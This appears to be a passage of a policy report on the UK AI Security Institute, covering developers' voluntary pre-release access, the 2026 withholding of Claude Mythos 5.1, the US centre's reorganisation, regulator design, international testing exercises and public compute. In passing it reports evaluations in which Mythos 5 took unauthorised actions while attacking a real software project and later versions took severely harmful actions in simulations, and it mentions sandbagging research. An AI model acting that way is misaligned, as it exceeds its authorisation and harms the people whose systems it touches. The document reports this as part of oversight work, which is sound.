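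Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help indirectly by setting requirements for private testing firms, especially those that check AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies laboratories and inspectors, could then approve firms that met the requirements. An energy regulator with two AI specialists could ask a power company for a report from an approved firm, instead of using its own staff to test the company's system. Ministers would have to widen AISI's remit to allow this.

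## Access, independence and cooperation among safety institutes

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that the institute had pre-release access to almost every frontier model, and that the government would consider regulation if voluntary access stopped working. Within weeks, voluntary access temporarily stopped working.

### How an institute gets to see a model

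AISI and its American counterpart rely mainly on voluntary agreements, often memoranda of understanding, which record the parties' intentions but are not normally legally binding. These agreements can still give testers extensive access. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers access to systems at several stages of development, configurations unavailable to the public, early safeguards, internal security information, and data on classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. A legislature listing what companies must share might not have thought to include many of these. Anthropic changed its defences in response to the researchers' findings.

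The US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

A contract for access binds both the institute and the developer. NIST, the US centre's parent body, reports that the centre has signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a common type of federal research contract, with the nonprofit OpenMined. A similar contract could oblige a developer to give the institute every new model for two years. If the developer broke it, the institute could sue, but any damages would probably come long after the model had gone on sale. The standard customer contract is much weaker. It gives testers only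 the public version, with the safeguards on, and may forbid the attacks they want to try.

Governments also buy AI, and can insist on testing it first. The US centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which purchases for federal agencies, evaluate models for USAi, a federal AI service. Such testing covers the model the government is about to buy, which may not be the developer's most capable one.

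Among the institutes compared below, only the EU's AI Office clearly has a statutory power to demand access, which does not depend on a developer's goodwill. A developer can still challenge a demand in court or hand over only what the law lists.

Testers need no permission to assess an open-weight model once the developer has published it. The US centre has assessed two such models from Chinese companies this year, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Western institutes' access is therefore most secure for models from China, but it begins only after release, when nobody can recall the files.

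| Basis | What testers can get | How they can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Early versions, weakened safeguards and internal documents, if the developer is willing | The developer does not send the next model |
| Contract | Whatever the parties wrote into it | It expires, or the developer breaks it and pays damages |
| Condition of purchase | The version on offer to the government | The developer gives up the sale, or the buyer drops the condition |
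| Statutory power | Whatever the law lists, with or without consent | Legislators repeal it, a court narrows it, or the developer leaves the market |
| Open weights | The whole model, after release | The developer keeps its next model closed |

An agreement can also be formally voluntary even when one party could penalise the other for refusing. To settle the June dispute over export controls, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Bove (2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the word "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the early access in that month's executive order. A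 developer that refuses AISI loses some goodwill with the UK government, but one that refuses the US government may lose its foreign customers for a time, as Anthropic did for 18 days.

### The autumn of 2026

By August, American officials were also influencing which organisations could use the strongest models. Anthropic's Glasswing programme and OpenAI's Daybreak programme give selected partners early access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that the partner lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

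On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported this in the following days, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, it was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public reason.

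AISI could still test Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the general public on the same day and which shares Mythos 5.1's underlying model. But Fable blocks some of the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos allows, so the tests would often have measured those blocks rather than the underlying model's capabilities.

The omission was awkward because AISI had the best outside evidence on the previous version, Mythos 5. During the July test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's own later assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. AISI had no chance to check this large improvement before release.

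Other access continued. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. On 10 September, after months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

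The official's account fits poorly with AISI's earlier testing of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. American testers may have finished with those models first. If not, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested. It is also unclear how many models AISI did not get to test. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, while Stan, summarizing Politico's reporting, names only Mythos 5.1.

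On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of 17 days runs from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. By then, Mythos 5.1 had been in use for 40 days. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November, so access did return in practice, at least from OpenAI.

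### What the episode says about voluntary access

The companies seem to have complied with the White House's request, although it had no published legal basis. They had good reason to, since the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models offline three months earlier. AISI's access therefore depends on the American government as well as the developers, even though that government is not a party to AISI's agreements with them.

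When the Mythos 5.1 story appeared, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The reversal a month later weakens the strongest version of this claim only somewhat, because officials who changed their minds in 17 days could do it again. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), written in July after Washington lifted the export controls, had already called the US approach volatile and argued that this volatility undercut global safety and governance.

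The episode is weaker evidence that developers want to escape testing. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was working with the US government to expand access to international partners. Nobody outside the company and the administration can tell whether it held the model back reluctantly or welcomed the excuse.

A British law would not necessarily have solved the problem. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A law making testing a condition of sale in Britain would have covered Opus 5.5, and Anthropic would have had to choose between defying the White House and delaying its British launch. But the law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations, and the models that most concern AISI may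 increasingly be ones that are not sold in Britain.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within NIST, its measurement and standards agency. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page, puts the institute's initial budget at $10 million. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It later evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the UK's AISI, the first joint evaluation by the two governments.

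In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that a few days earlier he had described it as a place where companies could have a model checked, and had said "we're not going to regulate it". The centre renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

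The US institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it evaluates threats from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, assesses rival countries' models, helps American industry, and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. These jobs can conflict. If CAISSI finds a serious flaw in an American model, it gives foreign regulators an argument for the rules it is supposed to oppose.

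CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

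#### The halt in publication

The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The public has seen few of them. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (cited in Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

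The halt was partial. After the reported order, the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and a joint evaluation with AISI of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. It has also continued to issue guidance on method, including a draft on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user, which is open for comment until February 2027. But both model assessments were of Chinese systems. If the missing assessments are of American models, the published record will make weaknesses in Chinese models easier to study than those in the leading American ones.

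Security is a reason not to publish a detailed report, which could help attackers, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the testing framework. The government finalised the framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A nonprofit, Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information.

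#### Closer to the White House

On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

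Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy.

A White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leadership closer to AI decisions. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It replied that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report from his science advisers on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

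The official's argument has some merit. If the government can take a model off the market within days, the people making that decision should hear from those who tested it. Supporters of the move also expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISSI had little formal independence to lose because, as a Commerce Department unit, it already answered to a secretary whom the president can dismiss.

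The reporting line still matters because Cairncross's office asked developers to keep models from AISI and refused to release documents on the testing framework. If the office now also directs CAISSI's senior staff, it can influence who tests a model, how they test it and whether anyone learns the result. Regular publication would be the best safeguard against misuse of that influence.

AISI is also part of the British government, and a minister removed bias from its priorities in 2025. But AISI still publishes evaluations of American models, and the government released the directors' November letter, which contained uncomfortable warnings, a day after they sent it.

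### Adviser or regulator

When the British government founded AISI in 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute would not be a regulator. After the 2024 election, Labour planned to make it an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Such a body usually has its own board and some distance from ministers, so the change would have protected AISI's independence without necessarily giving it powers over companies.

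ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to go much further. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator that could license developers, with a board that could order a model's shutdown. It describes three licences:

- a training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP, for which developers would submit plans for reducing risk and shutting the system down;
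- a compute licence for data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second, which would have to track their hardware and know their customers;
- an application licence for companies that build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they do not significantly raise its capabilities.

The thresholds show that such a regime would be hard to keep narrow. A data centre running at 10^17 FLOP per second would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach 10^25. One Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so about a hundred of them would reach that speed and need a licence. Many universities and mid-sized companies have that many. The proposal would also forbid using AI systems to improve other AI systems, which developers already do on a large scale.

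A more modest regulator would avoid these problems, and there is a serious case for building it out of AISI. Few people can test a frontier model well, so a separate regulator would have to hire from the same small group, probably on similar civil service pay, or rely on AISI for every technical judgment. Handing over a case also takes time. A second body starting from the beginning could hardly have reached a decision in the week or so between AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and the launch. Most importantly, AISI would be able to act on what it found.

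Opponents worry that developers would be less candid with testers who could also fine them. A developer that shows testers an unfinished safeguard is inviting them to break it. If the testers could then fine the developer for the weakness, its lawyers would want to review everything first, and engineers would stop volunteering information. Companies can still be compelled to disclose information, as banks routinely are by their supervisors, but compulsion encourages them to answer only what they are asked, and testers often don't know what to ask about a new model.

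Another objection is that AISI, as regulator, would be judging its own tests. If it cleared a model that later helped someone attack a hospital, it would have to consider whether its own evaluation had been good enough in order to decide whether the developer was at fault, and it would have an interest in the answer. This conflict would have arisen in the July 2026 incident, where AISI as regulator would have had to investigate its own test.

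Industries differ on whether the body that assesses safety should also regulate. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets the national standards. In British aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates the causes of crashes without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules. Frontier AI seems closer to aviation because its evaluations rely more on the testers' judgement than crash tests do. A carmaker can repeat a standardised crash test, whereas the results of an AI evaluation depend heavily on how well the testers elicit the model's abilities, and the methods change every few months.

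That favours a separate regulator, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended, but with a legal right of access for AISI. The regulator could rely on AISI's results and commission more tests when a company disputed them. Developers would still be somewhat less candid with AISI, because they would know that its findings would reach the regulator. Parliament could reduce this problem by barring the regulator from punishing a company solely for a weakness it had volunteered to AISI. This would cost more than a single body, and the regulator would still need some technical staff of its own.

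### Ten institutes compared

AISI started before the others. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) traces it to a taskforce that began work in April 2023. The later bodies differ so much that "institute" describes some of them only loosely. A dash in the table means the government does not seem to publish a separate figure for the institute.

| Country | Legal basis | Staff | Budget | Main work |
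|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Part of the Cabinet Office, with no statute | More than 100 technical experts | About $80 million a year, before the £120 million added in October 2026 | Tests before release, safety research, grants |
| United States | Unit of NIST, with no statutory power over developers | – | $10 million a year | Security tests, assessments of foreign models, guidance |
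| European Union | Part of the Commission, with powers under the AI Act | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not testers | – | Enforcement, evaluation, codes of practice |
| Japan | Set up in 2024 inside a public IT agency | About 30 in 2025 | – | Evaluation guides, joint tests |
| South Korea | The AI Basic Act provides for it; part of a state research institute | About 30 planned at its launch | – | Evaluation and safety research |
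| Singapore | University centre that the government designated in 2024 | – | S$50 million for the host centre from 2022 | Test methods, especially across languages |
| Canada | Set up in 2024 under the industry ministry | – | C$50 million over five years | Research, partly through grants |
| France | Network of existing state bodies, with no legal identity of its own | Drawn from its members | – | Evaluation research, support for regulators |
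| India | Part of a government AI programme | Mostly at partner universities | – | Research and tools suited to Indian conditions |
| Australia | Part of the industry department, announced in November 2025 | – | A$29.9 million | Monitoring risks, advice on gaps in the law |

The British figure comes from the Associated Press's estimate that CAISSI receives about an eighth of AISI's annual budget. AISI probably has more money each year than the American, Canadian, Australian and Singaporean institutes combined. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", partly because AISI has more overall capacity than CAISSI. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, and Britain has little control over them even though its institute is the best funded.

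Few safety institutes have both a legal basis and a large budget. South Korea established its institute in law, but the ministry holds the powers over companies. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but its staff also have to draft guidance and enforce the other rules in its remit. An institute of thirty people could not properly test every frontier model, even with a statutory right to access them all.

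### The international network

Most of these governments' AI safety institutes belong to a network intended for sharing work. It started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India is not a member.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The network's new name also described its work more accurately, because the members had mostly been comparing testing methods.

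The institutes had run three joint exercises by then. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, whether it invented facts, and its performance in several languages. Small differences in how the teams set up the same test changed the scores.

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the next exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it. The teams translated thousands of prompts and tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and were often somewhat weaker outside English. The teams also had both people and an AI model mark the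 same answers, and the two did not always agree. An institute that tests only in English, or leaves all the marking to a model, could therefore miss failures that people using other languages would encounter.

The network published its third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The members concentrated on testing methods and did not try to rank the models. They found that settings such as the number of attempts and the limit on an agent's steps could affect its results. They also found that a final score often did not show why an agent had failed, so testers needed to read the transcripts.

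The United States does not appear on the published lists of participants in the multilingual and agent exercises. It has cooperated more closely in bilateral work with Britain. AISI reported that the two countries' joint evaluation of Kimi K3 in July 2026 found that the model's cyber capabilities trailed those of leading American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July, 11 days after its launch. Two institutes working together could warn governments in that interval, although neither could have stopped the release.

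Drawing on its experience, the network published a first list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) followed after a meeting in Seoul that July. It covers how to run an evaluation, track its results and find errors in it, so a small institute can copy a tested procedure instead of inventing one. The document is voluntary, and the agreed practices don't oblige a member to publish a result or show it to the others.

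The members also want different things from the network. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the US centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for sound measurement. The Next Web's account of McBride's argument suggests that the US government might be wary because a British-led group of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

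Agreement on methods does not give members access to the models that other members test. Kenya's testers can follow the same procedure as AISI's, but they would need their own arrangement with OpenAI to use it on an unreleased model. Members could reduce this problem by accepting each other's results, so that a developer had to deal with only one or two institutes. The reports would need enough detail for other members to judge them, but the American centre has become less willing to publish.

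## How public compute fits in

Public compute is computing capacity for AI that a government pays for and allocates. Governments either buy specialised chips and pay for the buildings, power supply and staff to run them, or rent time on companies' machines. They offer this capacity free or below cost. An access agreement lets a safety institute see a developer's model, but the institute also needs computers for its own experiments. University researchers and small firms need them too, and few can afford machines like those of the large AI companies.

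### The British machines

The UK's main public compute programme is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Its first stage, backed by £250 million, centred on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge (Salmon, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, 2026). In DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), ministers promised more than £1 billion to expand the programme from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second.

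| Machine | Cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | £225 million | In full service since July 2025, with 5,448 Nvidia chips |
| Zenith, Cambridge | £36 million | An upgrade of Dawn with AMD chips and about six times its performance |
| AIRR's next supercomputer | £750 million | The search for a host began in July 2026. The first phase is due in early 2028 and the full service in 2029–30 |
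| National supercomputer, Edinburgh | Up to £750 million | The choice of supplier is due in early 2027 and the service in early 2028 |

Progress towards the twentyfold target has been slow. In April 2026 Narayan told MPs that Isambard-AI and Dawn had the same number of chips as when they launched in July 2025. Zenith has since added capacity, but Dawn was small, with 1,024 Intel chips. Most of the increase therefore depends on the next AIRR supercomputer and a planned cloud service. The Edinburgh machine is a separate project, mainly for scientific simulation, although it will also run AI.

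Edinburgh's planned supercomputer shows how easily such plans slip. The Conservative government announced it in 2023. Labour cancelled it in August 2024, arguing that its predecessor had never set aside the money, and revived it in June 2025. DSIT then expected the machine in 2027, but EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre that will run it, now expects to open the service in the first quarter of 2028.

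The existing national machine, ARCHER2, closed in November 2026, so there will be a gap of more than a year. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called the decision inexplicable. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) had estimated that the machine returned £8.30 for every £1 of public funding. If that estimate is roughly right, the gap will cost the country more than it saves.

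### Who gets time on them

AIRR awards computing time in GPU hours. A GPU is the type of chip used for most AI work, and one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour. The limits below come from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

| Route | For whom | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
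| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 over three months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | Up to 20,000 over three months |
| AI Open Access | Projects in the government's priority sciences | 50,000 to 1.4 million over 6 or 12 months |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups backed by a £500 million government fund | Up to 1 million |
| AISI | The institute's own work | A dedicated share, with no published figure |

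The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million GPU hours, enough for only five projects of the maximum size. Each applicant had to review up to five rival proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline was rejected automatically. Officials sorted the proposals into three tiers, gave priority to the top tier, and could use a partial lottery to allocate the remaining hours within the middle tier. Having applicants review each other's proposals saves the months it can take to recruit expert reviewers, although applicants may know less about a proposal than a specialist would.

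Companies get compute but no cash, and subsidy rules limit how much of a project the compute can cover. A small firm developing a product close to market can receive up to 45% of its project's costs as compute. If the compute is worth £90,000, the firm has to spend at least £110,000 of its own money on salaries and other costs. The government can pause anyone's access when it needs the machine for something urgent.

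In its first year, Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. About three quarters of its time goes to academic research and a quarter to companies, and it runs at over 90% of capacity (Olson, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, 2026). Bristol reports that every call for applications has been oversubscribed. London Economics' evaluation for the government found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied, but that demand was beginning to approach the limit.

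### How far 5,448 chips go

One of Isambard-AI's chips can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in AI training. In a large training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other, so a developer might achieve 40% of that speed. If a single project had the whole machine:

5,448 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (2.2 × 10^18) ≈ 4.6 million seconds, or 53 days

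The machine would therefore need about 53 days to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about 530 days to reach the 10^26 FLOP used in American state laws. The government's figure of 21 exaFLOPS makes the machine look about four times as fast, because manufacturers quote their highest speeds for simplified, low-precision arithmetic.

Training a model with 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million GPU hours, nearly the entire Open Access budget. But the largest award is 1.4 million hours, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough to train a useful specialised model or a general one well behind the frontier.

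The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to do that much computation. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their newest models, but it is probably more than for Grok 4. Olson reports that Anthropic can use more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at one data centre in Tennessee, about 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has. At Isambard-AI's speed per chip, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in 13 days.

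The gap in money is wider. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. At that rate, they would spend the cost of Isambard-AI, about $300 million, in three and a half hours, and the £2 billion that the UK has committed to public compute up to 2030 in less than a day and a half.

A government would have to spend on a much larger scale to train a frontier model, but most other uses need far less computing power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which would fit in the memory of about a dozen of Isambard-AI's chips. The machine could therefore easily be used to test a large open-weight model, though not to train one.

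### Testing AI without the developer

DSIT promised AISI dedicated capacity on AIRR and let the institute decide how to use it. This gives AISI independence from developers when it studies open-weight models. It can run Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 on a British machine without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot record the testers' questions. AISI can also retrain these models, which experiments on sandbagging require.

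Public compute helps much less with tests of closed models. These tests normally run on the developer's own computers or on a cloud service it has approved, because handing over the trained parameters would risk the developer's most valuable asset. More supercomputers like Isambard would not have helped AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic withheld the model.

Defenders of public compute can reply that open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so AISI can soon study similar abilities and develop better tests before it sees the next closed model. That is useful for research, but it comes too late to inform the decision on whether to release the original. A legal right of access would address that problem directly, and it would be more valuable if public compute gave AISI secure machines for running a developer's model.

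### Universities and small firms

Academics' case for public compute is that it supports work companies have little reason to do. Bristol lists language models for Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, and a project that uses cameras to spot illness in a herd of 200 dairy cows. Olson describes Oxford researchers who are training AI to help design personalised cancer vaccines. In a May 2026 survey, 87% of Isambard-AI's users told its operators that they could not have done their work without it.

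That figure is encouraging, but people who receive something free have a reason to call it essential. The same caution applies to users' claims about results. Salmon reports that about two fifths of AIRR's users credited it with new innovations, products or services. A companion study put the return on Britain's AI compute investments at £6 for every £1 of public money. Any such estimate depends heavily on how much of the research would have happened anyway on rented or university machines.

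The lottery in the Open Access call could provide better evidence of what the compute adds. If officials draw lots among middle-tier applicants of similar quality, they could check two years later how much more the winners had published or sold than the losers.

Independent research on AI itself is a smaller part of the programme. Bristol lists AI safety and security among the subjects studied on Isambard-AI, but the largest awards go to six priority areas, which include fusion energy, materials science and medical research but not AI safety. An academic who wanted to investigate bias in hiring models would probably have to use the Gateway route. Its 10,000 hours may well be enough, since most audits need far less computing than training does.

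Small firms have shown the strongest demand. In June 2026 Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months, for a total of over 67 million GPU hours. Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million in a year, even if every chip ran continuously and nobody else used it. The government doubled the fund's allocation, which leaves less for other users until the government buys more machines.

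Free compute attracts some requests from people who would not pay for it. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the Bristol centre, told Olson that charging would push out some projects with high social value. Charging companies a modest fee while keeping access free for universities would avoid much of that problem and show which firms needed the time most. The subsidy rules already partly have this effect because they make firms pay for the rest of the project.

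Public compute also covers only part of a start-up's needs. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the Rapid Access route is for products that have not yet reached the market. A firm that develops a successful diagnostic model must pay a commercial provider to run it for hospitals, which may cost more than the training did.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Supporters of public compute got their best example in June, when two Anthropic models went offline for 18 days. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* argues that a country renting its AI from abroad lets "someone else" hold "the off switch". One answer is a model that a British company can run on its own computers. Cosine, a start-up, is using Isambard-AI to train a language model partly on British data and plans to offer it to banks and other regulated businesses in early 2027. A bank running the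 model itself could keep its customers' data in-house and would have a fallback if an American service became unavailable.

Such a model could be good enough without matching frontier models, because a bank that wants summaries of internal reports does not need a system that can prove theorems. But the bank could get much the same protection from a Chinese open-weight model, at no cost to the taxpayer. Olson replies that British customers can influence what a domestic model learns to do. Banks may also have security reasons to avoid a Chinese model. Whether these advantages justify the expense depends on how good Cosine's model is, which nobody outside the company can judge before its release.

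Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith still depend on chips from the American companies Nvidia, Intel and AMD. This leaves Britain less immediately exposed than renting a model would, because the US government could not switch off a computer in Bristol as it switched off Anthropic's service. But it could restrict the supply of replacements, and a machine without spare parts or updated software would gradually become less useful.

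Ministers want to reduce this risk by buying new types of chip for AIRR. Under DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), £400 million of the next supercomputer's £750 million budget will go on specialised hardware. Of this, £150 million is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy chips that meet a set standard. This gives a young company a customer before it has a finished product. The other £350 million of the budget covers chips from established suppliers, the data centre and other infrastructure.

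This could help British chip designers, but the plan does not reserve the money for them. The government acknowledges that it cannot reproduce the whole supply chain, and factories in Taiwan would probably still make the chips. Britain would likely gain a wider choice of suppliers, which is worth having, but it would remain far from independent.

### How other countries do it

The United States started its National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. An official task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot combined time on existing federal supercomputers with chips, cloud credits and other services donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. This got researchers started quickly at little public cost. It also made some researchers dependent on the companies they might want to study, which weakens the case for the pilot as a source of independent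 scrutiny.

California's CalCompute is still mostly a plan. SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to report by January 2027. This provision takes effect only if legislators fund it, a condition that does not apply to the law's rules for developers.

The EU has a larger programme. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with training and support for researchers and start-ups. It also wants to help fund up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At the speed assumed for Isambard-AI, one gigafactory could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. This makes the EU's programme the only one of the five that would bring public money close to frontier training. Private investors are supposed to provide much of the funding,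 and they will want paying customers, which may leave less computing time for academics.

In India, private companies own the machines. The government approves providers, negotiates prices and subsidises the fee users pay, which was about ₹65 (under $1) per GPU hour in 2025. By then the pool had grown to about 38,000 chips, seven times as many as Isambard-AI has. India can expand the pool without building a data centre, and the fee discourages users from asking for more than they need. But chips spread among many providers cannot easily be used together for one large training run, and the state keeps no hardware if a provider leaves.

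Britain is moving towards a mix of these methods. DSIT plans to rent cloud capacity alongside its supercomputers and is looking for private partners to help build and run new ones. Renting seems better for small or irregular jobs. Owning a machine makes more sense for sensitive work, such as testing how well a model answers questions about weapons, and for users who can keep it busy all year, as Isambard-AI's users do.

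### Obsolescence, energy and chip makers

AI hardware ages quickly. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. DSIT expected demand for frontier compute to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, so even a twentyfold expansion would leave Britain further behind the leading developers than it was in 2025.

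Even at a lower rank, Isambard-AI can do the same research as on its first day, and its users take up all its capacity. Loss of rank is a much stronger objection to buying a machine to compete at the frontier than to buying one for medical researchers. DSIT's phased plan for the next supercomputer also lets officials choose some of the chips later, when they know what is available.

Delays are more damaging, because a machine that arrives two years late loses part of its useful life before anyone uses it. The roadmap warned in July 2025 that most of the country's public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. DSIT promised regular replacement and longer-term funding to prevent this, but the closure of ARCHER2 suggests the problem remains.

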